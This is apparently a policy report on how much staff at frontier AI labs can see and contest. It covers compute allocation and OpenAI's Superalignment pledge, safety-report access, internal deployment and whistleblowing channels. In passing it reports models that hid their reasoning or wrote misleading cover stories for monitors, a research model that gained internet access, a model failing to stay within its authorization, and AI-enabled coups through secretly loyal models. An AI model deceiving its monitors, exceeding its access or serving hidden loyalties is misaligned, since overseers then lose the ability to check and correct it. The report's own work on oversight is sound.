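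The objection is weaker when a company informs only its own staff, but it still applies because employees talk and change jobs. Buck often hears "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another. A method that thousands of employees understand will probably reach a competitor eventually, even if nobody copies a file.

### What employees learn without formal barriers

Giving employees access to more documents would not make all of them well informed. Buck's estimate of how much insiders know is for technical employees. A recruiter or a database engineer probably learns less, and would still need time to read about other teams' work.

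Buck and Anders most value knowledge of safety work, including the details of character training, which shapes how a model behaves, and of how companies combine safety training with training for ability. They rank technical advances in model design last, below early news of capabilities, because they think no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 (2018) matters much for understanding whether a model will pursue the wrong aims.

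This ranking weakens the case for blanket secrecy, since what a rival would most like to copy is often not what a safety critic most needs. One exception is how companies train reasoning models. The authors wish they knew more about this, because some training may put pressure on the written reasoning that researchers rely on to check a model. The unwritten reasoning that Mikita Balesni opposed at OpenAI is a clearer exception, because that change in architecture would determine how much anyone could check.

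Employees learn useful things from working together that aren't in any document, such as who takes a bad test result seriously and who explains it away. Buck and Anders consider this important and hard for outsiders to judge, although nobody is keeping it secret. Need-to-know groups could make it harder for colleagues to judge too, because people in separate groups rarely see one another make decisions.

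Insiders disagree about how much their private information matters. Anecdotally, some moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after seeing how their company trains models, while others say what they learned made little difference.

### Which information to restrict

The table below compares the harm a theft would cause with the benefit of letting more staff examine each kind of information. The entries are this report's own judgments, not measurements or any lab's classification scheme. Harm here means harm done through a rival or an attacker. It excludes embarrassment to the company, which a manager may be tempted to call a security risk.

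| Information | Cost of theft | Benefit of wider scrutiny | Do the two aims conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | Low, if staff can test the model without copying it | Rarely |
| Architectures and training methods | High | Usually modest, but high if a change hides the model's reasoning | Often |
| Test results | Low for scores, high for working attack methods | High | Rarely, if the lab separates the two |
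| Incident reports | High until the lab fixes the flaw, then low | High | For a time |
| Compute shares | Moderate for exact figures, low for broad shares | High | Partly |
| Reasons for decisions | Low for safety reasons, higher for business plans | High | Rarely, if the lab separates the two |

Weights are the easiest case because people can use a model without being able to copy it. An employee can use an ordinary interface to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, while the weights stay on a protected machine. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need deeper access, but they can run their experiments on that machine too.

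Designs are the hardest information to share safely, because a useful idea may fit into a sentence and a lab cannot take it back from someone who has understood it. For most design changes, a small group of cleared reviewers is probably enough. When a change affects how well people can monitor the model, the lab could tell all staff about the effect and keep the method restricted. For example, it could announce that the new model writes down much less of its reasoning. Staff could then object to the change, but they could not propose a better design without knowing the method, so at least some of the cleared reviewers should not report to the project's leader.

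A lab can tell its staff what share of hacking tasks a model completed and share the successful attacks only with the team that needs them. An engineer looking for a missing test needs only each test's date, model version and result. A rival could learn something from the score, but much less than from the model's training method.

A lab needs to be more cautious when a flaw is unrepaired, because a full incident report would show an attacker how to get in. But people who run similar systems need to know quickly that something went wrong, or they may leave the same flaw in place. The lab can immediately tell them what to switch off, then circulate the full report after the repair. This only works if somebody sets a date for the full report, because a lab that waits until every related weakness is fixed may never circulate it.

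Exact compute figures can reveal that a large training run has begun. The share of compute used for safety research, rounded and averaged over a few months, reveals much less but is still precise enough to check against a lab's promise.

Labs often discuss the reasons for a decision alongside other secrets. The OpenAI executive meetings that someone allegedly recorded covered partnerships and government business as well as research, and a lab has good grounds for keeping a full transcript from most of its staff. It can still give them a separate note explaining why it judged a model safe enough to use, which evidence it relied on and who disagreed. The note would be of little use to a thief, and it would show employees with contrary evidence which claim to dispute.

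## Can staff check how compute is used?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, people familiar with the work of the main team doing this research said the team had never received close to that much. OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise. Few employees could have worked out who was right, because most see only a small part of how their company divides its compute.

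### How a lab divides its compute

A lab owns or rents many specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Its leaders divide them between training new models, running existing models for customers and smaller research experiments, and then divide the research portion among teams. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and that a team that needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. People close to the company told The Irish Times that researchers who did not work on language models often got no compute, or too little to test their ideas properly.

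In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about how to allocate it. Customers use the same compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

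A team with a compute budget may still have to wait for chips. On a shared cluster, researchers typically submit experiments as jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues them and starts each one when enough chips are available. Jobs that managers give high priority, such as the main training run for the next flagship model, can skip the queue and may interrupt other jobs, which later resume from their last saved state. Two teams with the same budget can therefore get very different amounts of work done if one has reserved chips and the other has to wait for idle ones.

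The executives who set compute budgets see the totals, and the finance and infrastructure staff who support them presumably see much of the same data. A researcher can normally see her own team's budget, jobs and refused requests. She may also see how busy one cluster is without knowing how many others the company has. Labs have published almost nothing about who can see more than this.

The distinction between training a model and running a finished one, known as inference, is also becoming less clear. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said the company's models are now essentially in constant training, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said. If OpenAI's own managers no longer separate the two, an employee who obtained the compute totals would still have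 trouble interpreting them.

### What a refused request proves

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and has promised 20,000 of them to safety research. A safety team with 2,000 chips asks for 3,000 more, and an executive refuses by email, citing a shortage. The team can't tell from the email whether the lab has kept its promise. Other safety teams may already be using the remaining 18,000 chips, as promised, or they may be using only 1,000 while the other 17,000 are used to answer customers' questions.

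The refusal is therefore very weak evidence. If the executive would refuse 90% of the time when the lab was keeping its promise and 95% of the time when it was breaking it, a researcher should raise her estimate of a broken promise from, for example, 50% to about 51%. Further refusals add little if they all have the same cause. To learn more, she needs to know the lab's total compute, the total that safety teams receive, and the rule for deciding what counts as safety.

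An executive may also refuse a request for compute because he thinks the research is unpromising. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after the leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, according to people close to him. He wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data. Others familiar with the dispute told The Irish Times that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and had more faith in the company's existing language-model design. Tworek at least knew who disagreed with him and why, but a team that is told only that compute is short can't respond to an objection to its science.

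### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI stated its compute promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), and the two versions differ. In the opening lines, the company announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share of the compute it already had, spread over four years, to the problem of "superintelligence alignment", meaning getting AI far more capable than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

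Someone who read only the opening would probably conclude that the team was getting the compute. In the later version, OpenAI committed it to the research problem, which other teams could also work on. Both versions cover only compute that OpenAI had already secured, but other people's descriptions of the pledge soon dropped that limit. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", leaving out "to date", so its readers could easily have thought the pledge included future purchases. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's comment at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

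The team lasted less than a year. Both its leaders left in the week of 13 May 2024, and on 17 May Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* also quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

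OpenAI closed the team the same Friday and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The company described this as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. On Saturday, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and said they were willing to delay a release if the model had not met the company's safety bar. The parts of their reply that Axios and Kahn quote do not address compute.

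In Kahn's article of 21 May, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, although its total compute budget never came near 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team that its requests for flex compute had been refused, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

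Most of the sources said the problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company. One said the team had had trouble from the start. According to the sources, only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute. If so, the team's share depended on his standing with his colleagues, even though the company had announced a percentage.

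Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. The sources' accounts agree with one another and with what Leike said under his own name, so the team was probably short of compute. OpenAI may still have kept its pledge, because it had promised the compute to a problem that other teams might also have been working on.

OpenAI relied on that difference when it finally answered. In July 2024 five US senators sent it questions, the first of which, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), was whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said was for at least 20% of the resources it had secured, over several years, and had always been meant for safety efforts across the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety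 in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company also assured the senators that its employees had ways to raise safety concerns. In a post on X on 1 August, reproduced by NDTV, Altman repeated the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources". He, too, left out that it covered only compute secured by July 2023.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it mentioned many teams. But "safety" is a much wider category than "superintelligence alignment". In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer. If it now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it could meet the target without devoting any extra compute to superintelligence alignment.

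### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. It might mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. These readings imply very different amounts of compute once a company's total compute starts growing.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a year in 2023, and that amount grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Pilz and colleagues found this growth rate for leading AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Applying it to a single company's whole stock is an assumption. If the lab sets aside 20 units a year, their share of its compute after *t* years is 20% divided by 2.5 to the power *t*. The last column shows how much the lab would have to set aside if it had promised 20% of each year's total.

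| Time since the pledge | Lab's total compute | Fixed set-aside | Its share of the total | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| One year | 250 | 20 | 8% | 50 |
| Two years | 625 | 20 | 3.2% | 125 |
| Three years | 1,562.5 | 20 | about 1.3% | 312.5 |

If each row is one year's use, the fixed set-aside totals 80 units over four years and the growing one totals 507.5, more than six times as much. The result does not depend much on the growth rate. If the lab's compute only doubled each year, the fixed set-aside would still fall to 2.5% of the lab's compute after three years. At 5% a year, the team would get 5 units annually, or 20 in all, about a twenty-fifth of what the growing set-aside would provide.

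According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the Superalignment team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. In the example, the lab's total would have grown to about 215 units by May 2024, ten months after the pledge. A set-aside of 20 units would then be about 9% of the total, and one of 5 units about 2.3%. So 1% to 2% is far short of the first reading but only a little short of the second. Under the third reading, the lab could fully defend that share. It could also point out that the four years do not end until July 2027.

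The age of the hardware also makes the comparison harder. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so if the team had older chips than the rest of the lab, its share would be larger when measured in chips than in calculations. "Secured" is ambiguous too, as it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger.

Even with access to every budget, an employee could not have told whether OpenAI was keeping this promise until someone in authority specified the starting quantity, the unit, the timetable and the work that counted. If these had been written down, that employee could have checked in a few minutes.

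### What labs have disclosed since

Companies revealed little in 2025 and 2026 about how they divide their compute. In the clearest statement so far, carried by The Irish Times, Mark Chen claimed that long-term, foundational research gets the majority of OpenAI's compute. He also mentioned "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product.

Chen and the employees who complained could both be right. If he counts developing the next large language model as foundational research, that work might use most of the company's compute while researchers on other subjects get very little. An employee who can see the project list could confirm that there are hundreds of projects, but not how compute is divided among them, since a project may have anywhere from ten chips to ten thousand. To check whether foundational research gets most of the compute, the employee would need the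 company-wide totals and Chen's definition of research.

The 1% to 2% figure comes from The New Yorker's reporting, and OpenAI did not publish it. Former members of the team could partly check it, because they would remember their own budget and which chips their jobs ran on, but they would still need the company's total. No frontier lab appears to have published an audited figure for how much money it spent or compute it used on safety research in those two years.

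Reorganisations make such a figure harder to produce. In 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and made senior staff in separate teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The work may continue at the same level, but it no longer has a single budget that an employee could compare from quarter to quarter, and a biology team may use the same chips for product and safety work.

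### Runs that most staff do not know about

Staff may also fail to notice a large use of compute that nobody promised or announced. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the most serious version of this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a few people in control of very advanced AI could use it to seize power, for instance by keeping the strongest capabilities to themselves or by training systems to be secretly loyal to them. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed many others to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI systems that do the same work would remove that obstacle. They recommend safeguards including closer oversight of how labs use AI internally and wider sharing of information about what the systems can do.

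There is no good public evidence that a frontier lab has hidden a large training run from its own safety staff. But a project group behind need-to-know barriers could train a stronger model than its colleagues expect, and the people who would normally prepare tests for it would then start months late. Other teams might notice their jobs waiting longer for compute, but a surge in ChatGPT use would have the same effect.

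A large run is hard to hide from anyone who can see the full record of compute use, because the chips it uses are unavailable for other work. A lab with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the known projects, customer service, repairs and idle time add up to 180 million, something else has used 36 million, equivalent to nearly 17,000 chips running continuously for the whole quarter. An employee who saw that gap would not know what the chips were doing, but she could ask what used the missing 36 million chip-hours.

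This check would miss small runs. Adjusting a finished model usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it, so someone could probably give a model a hidden loyalty without leaving a visible gap in the quarterly total. Investigators would have to examine the model and its training records to find the hidden loyalty.

### A compute record that staff could use

Forethought's concerns and the Superalignment dispute both point towards an internal compute record. The scheduler on a shared cluster normally logs much of what it needs already, including who submitted a job, when it ran and on how many chips. A lab would have to add the type of chip, the purpose of the job and the name of the person who approved it, along with any request that an executive refused and the reason. It could then give different people different amounts of detail:

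- All staff could see rounded quarterly shares for training, customers, safety research and other research, with the definitions of those categories and the amount the lab had promised to each.
- Team leaders could also see how much safety teams had requested and received, so that a team could compare its refusals with everyone else's.
- A few reviewers who do not report to the project leaders could see every job, including the secret ones, and compare the total with the capacity of the lab's data centres and the bills from its cloud suppliers.

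The reviewers matter most for detecting secret runs. A leader can hide a run by mislabeling it or keeping it off the shared scheduler, but altering a supplier's bill is much harder. The reviewers could also confirm that machines had stopped when a lab said it had paused training, as OpenAI did in 2026.

Besides the risk of leaks to rivals, managers could reasonably object that publishing shares of compute might make arguments over allocation more bitter and would give teams an incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety research. This mislabelling is a serious problem because OpenAI's two descriptions of its pledge already differ on which work counts. Each quarter, reviewers could inspect a sample of the jobs labelled "safety" and report how many they would have classified differently.

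OpenAI's recent arrangements with outside evaluators do not clearly fill the gap. The company's list of what evaluators may see, quoted by TheZvi, includes intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but does not mention compute budgets or a full list of training runs. Apollo Research plans to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers. It will receive selected models, the relevant training records and compute for its own tests. With a record of OpenAI's compute use, Apollo could also check whether the selection had left out a large training run.

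## How safety evidence reaches staff, and who can contest a decision

A safety decision at a frontier lab usually begins with test results. Specialists write them up, colleagues comment, executives decide, and a board either oversees the decision or hears about it afterwards. An objection is easiest to act on at the start, when a tester can run the test again. Later, executives would have to change a decision they have already made, perhaps after people have come to depend on the model.

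### Anthropic's path from test to board

The most detailed public account of this process is Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, what protections are in place, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

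Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

| Step | Who gets the full version | Who gets less | What an objection can do |
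|---|---|---|---|
| Experts test the models and draft the report | The experts | The policy promises other staff nothing yet | Prompt another test or a different conclusion |
| Anthropic asks for internal feedback | Presumably the colleagues it asks | The policy still promises other staff nothing | Change the draft and reach the people who decide |
| The chief executive and the officer decide | Both, with the feedback | Nobody else has a promised role | Stop or delay the plan, if it persuades them |
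| The board and the Trust learn of the decision | Both, with the feedback | Nobody else has a promised role | Usually, persuade them to seek a reversal |
| Staff receive the final report | At least 200 employees | Other regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted version | Reopen the decision or influence the next report |
| Anthropic publishes the report | Outside reviewers, if there is a review | The public gets a redacted version | Add outside pressure for a change |

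Most staff therefore have no right to see the evidence until the two executives have approved the report. The main exception is anyone Anthropic asks for feedback on the draft, but the policy does not specify how many people it asks or who chooses them. Their comments go to the board and the Trust with the report. If the chief executive overrules a reviewer, the directors can still read her objection without her having to contact them secretly.

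The board now has less opportunity to intervene before a model is deployed than it did under the May 2025 version of the policy. In that version, Anthropic promised that executives would share a decision to deploy a model, and the evidence, with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The 2026 policy requires executives to share these "promptly" after approval, so directors may learn of a decision that staff are already carrying out. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies create, which gives an employee who thinks this argument is wrong two more bodies to persuade.

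### Which employees can read the full report

Anthropic has changed its rules on staff access to safety evidence twice since 2025. The May 2025 policy promised summaries to regular-clearance staff, apparently meaning employees with the ordinary level of internal access, and a minimally redacted text to a smaller group. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 promised all regular-clearance staff the final report without redactions. In July the company changed this, promising the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. It said some information relevant to its risk assessment was sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization, especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

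Ordinary staff are still better off than in 2025, when they were guaranteed only a summary. But the minimum of 200 readers stays the same as the company grows. That would have been one employee in eight when Anthropic had 1,600 people, and would be one in 25 if it had 5,000. The company can give the full report to more people than the minimum. Even with only 200 readers, at least one would report a given mistake about 87% of the time, assuming the 1% chance per reader used in the earlier illustration. That figure would be lower if most of the 200 came from the teams that ran the tests, which the policy does not rule out.

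An employee with the redacted version has a harder time contesting a decision, because Anthropic accepts that the missing information may matter to its conclusion about risk. She might object to a weak argument and learn that the stronger evidence is in a passage she cannot read. Anthropic has promised to disclose each redaction in the public version, but its policy contains no such promise for the staff version.

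The employees with the full text have one specific use for it, which is to prompt an outside review. Anthropic must commission one if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The policy expects employees to speak up if they think the public version omits such information, and they need to persuade only one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. Below the capability threshold, this route does not guarantee a review, but the Trust can request one at any time, a power it gained in April 2026, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

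The same page gives an example of what a careful reader might find in an internal report. In 2024 Anthropic tested some models without basic techniques for drawing out their abilities, such as letting them reason step by step. Omitting these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but it disclosed the omission in its internal report, so a colleague who disagreed could have asked for the tests to be rerun.

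### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a model's deployment, testing it further or strengthening its protections. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse that decision. An objection is therefore most likely to succeed while the group is still considering its recommendation.

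OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is less than Anthropic offers, and it helps only employees who know there is a decision to ask about. The company is rewriting the framework, so this may change.

An employee who gets the summary may still have trouble using it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If a safeguard stops 90% of test attacks, for example, an engineer who thinks that is too low has no required figure to cite.

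The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case when a model reaches certain danger levels. A corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before the model launches publicly, and for some dangers Google DeepMind has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. An earlier version named the company's AGI Safety Council as one of the bodies that might conduct the review. The framework does not commit the company to sharing the safety case or a summary of it with ordinary staff, so they may have to rely on colleagues involved in the review to learn what it contains.

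### What OpenAI's board did not know

OpenAI's history shows that a board can know less than some of the company's engineers. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board the two companies had set up to review such releases. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

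OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. According to reporting that Transformer collected, Sutskever, who was also a director, had compiled 20 examples of Altman allegedly misleading executives.

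OpenAI disputed the importance of these complaints. Its new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that it was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But The Washington Post, cited by Transformer, reported that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators. Altman had already returned as chief executive, and anyone who knew of a skipped safety review would have had to give their name to report it.

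About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he was back within days. This is evidence that employees acting together can reverse a board's decision about who leads the company, but weak evidence that they can change a decision about a model's safety. Most of them knew little about the board's reasons and would have had no comparable reason to unite over a test result.

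OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risk in one week, to meet a launch date that leaders had already chosen. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said they were sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

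This dispute is about process and does not establish that GPT-4o was dangerous. A tester who found a problem on the sixth day could still have told an executive. But the executive would have had to cancel a launch that colleagues were preparing to celebrate, so the tester would probably have needed much stronger evidence than she would have needed a month earlier.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work more than once in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1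 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration in the network's address system. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop command.

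These pauses followed incidents and test results, and it is not public whether any employee's objection contributed to them. Two employees had warned executives about security months before the July attack, but only the attack led to a slowdown. Their warning may still have helped the company decide what to repair.

Late in September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. The decision is good evidence that poor behaviour in tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It shows less about the influence of ordinary staff, because nobody has disclosed who first proposed holding the model back, how many people saw the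 results or whether any executive disagreed. Jain's statement also doesn't make clear exactly where the bar was, so an employee could not use it to argue that another model falls short.

Stopping work sets a lab back, which gives executives a reason to demand strong evidence from anyone who proposes it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of its pause and could not know whether they were applying comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incident. If so, a lab can slow down before something goes wrong. But Anthropic's statement, as InfoCom relays it, does not identify who asked for the delay, so the proposal could equally have come from a researcher or an executive.

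OpenAI may have given its staff an earlier chance to object. Its 28 September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, though it treats a full safety case as an aspiration for now. The documentation would at least contain claims that employees could dispute while the model was still in training, if they could read it.

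### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

By November, the doubts at both companies had spread beyond individual launches. People told Mills, for her Axios report of 24 November, that researchers had found some models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, but others were not convinced. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

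OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills's report makes it unlikely that the doubts are confined to one unhappy team, but it cannot establish what share of staff hold them or how many of the sources had read the test results themselves. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news report, but they are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and some of them worked elsewhere. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter.

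It is harder to tell whether the doubts changed anything. OpenAI's executives may have introduced the new requirements because they listened to worried staff, or simply in reaction to the July attack. At Anthropic, the head of alignment quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, on X in September and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A senior researcher could evidently voice this concern in public when Amodei shared it, but that doesn't show that a junior employee could challenge his judgment about a particular model.

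### Why internal deployment is the hardest decision to contest

Some people in Mills' report suggested keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping the models internal would also shift the most consequential decisions to a setting where staff have the least chance of contesting them.

Staff who want to stop a public release have a known deadline, but internal use often grows gradually. One team tries the model, other teams ask for it, someone connects it to the code repository, and eventually it works overnight without supervision. Each change may look too small to justify a formal objection. According to IT之家, OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A reviewer who approved a model for fixing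 bugs might reasonably object to it having all that access, but she can do so only if someone tells her about the additions.

When a model is due for public release, an employee who predicts a fault can also appeal to the company's interest in avoiding public embarrassment. With an internal model, she has to persuade people who benefit from using it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic has developed two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and that its researchers use the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work. An engineer who wants to withdraw such a model is asking her colleagues to give up a tool that speeds up their work, and managers to accept that the next model will take longer.

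Formal evidence may also arrive late. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company has determined that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as posing such risks. If no published analysis covers those risks, Anthropic has 30 days from its determination to publish one. For example, if staff begin using a model on 1 September and the company makes the determination on 15 October, the analysis is due by 14 November, more than ten weeks after they started using it. The policy requires the next Risk Report to examine whether the decision to deploy the model was reasonable, but by then an objection can only end or restrict the model's use.

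Some people at Anthropic review models before internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes that process and includes a section in which Claude itself reviews the risk assessment. But the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not guarantee staff access to the earlier review, and Model 2 was already in heavy use by the time of the August report. In that report, Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category of risk that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems.

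Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also criticizes Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company at length and listed safety decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying Mythos. If Calvin is right, an employee who objects to an internal deployment can cite the company's voluntary policy but may be unable to cite the compliance framework.

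When a lab uses a model internally rather than selling it as a product, its employees are the users, so an engineer may see the model ignore an instruction or work around a permission long before any report appears. But she sees only her own sessions, and might dismiss a problem as a glitch when colleagues on ten other teams have noticed it too. A lab could let staff search one another's incident reports, with sensitive details removed.

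A lab could also set dates for internal deployment decisions, which now lack them. On a Monday, for example, it could announce that a model is due to gain permission to change the main code repository on Thursday, attach the relevant test results and name the person who will decide. An engineer with contrary evidence would know where to send it and have three days to do so. Managers may resist waiting three days for each major permission at a company that has allowed only 24 hours to test a model's alignment before opening it to wide internal use.

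## Internal reporting channels

An engineer who objects to a deployment can usually begin with the people running it. A formal reporting channel is meant to give her another way to raise the concern if they ignore her or she suspects one of them of hiding something. It usually consists of a hotline or web form, staff who receive the reports, and a written policy on how they must respond. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns from inside AI companies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's 13-page policy as the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published.

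### A missing test at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has one procedure for misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies, and another for AI safety concerns, which include failures to follow its safety framework. Suppose the engineer who found no hacking test for a model already in use works at OpenAI. She has no way of knowing whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which would be misconduct, or forgot it, which would be a safety concern.

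What OpenAI promises an employee who reports a concern depends on whether the report is classified as misconduct or safety. For a misconduct report, the company aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally sends an update within 30 days. For a safety report, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and it promises no date for a reply. The review suits a disagreement over whether a safeguard is strong enough, which an investigator cannot settle by interviewing witnesses, but it is poorly suited to a report of a missing test, because whether the test took place is a question of fact.

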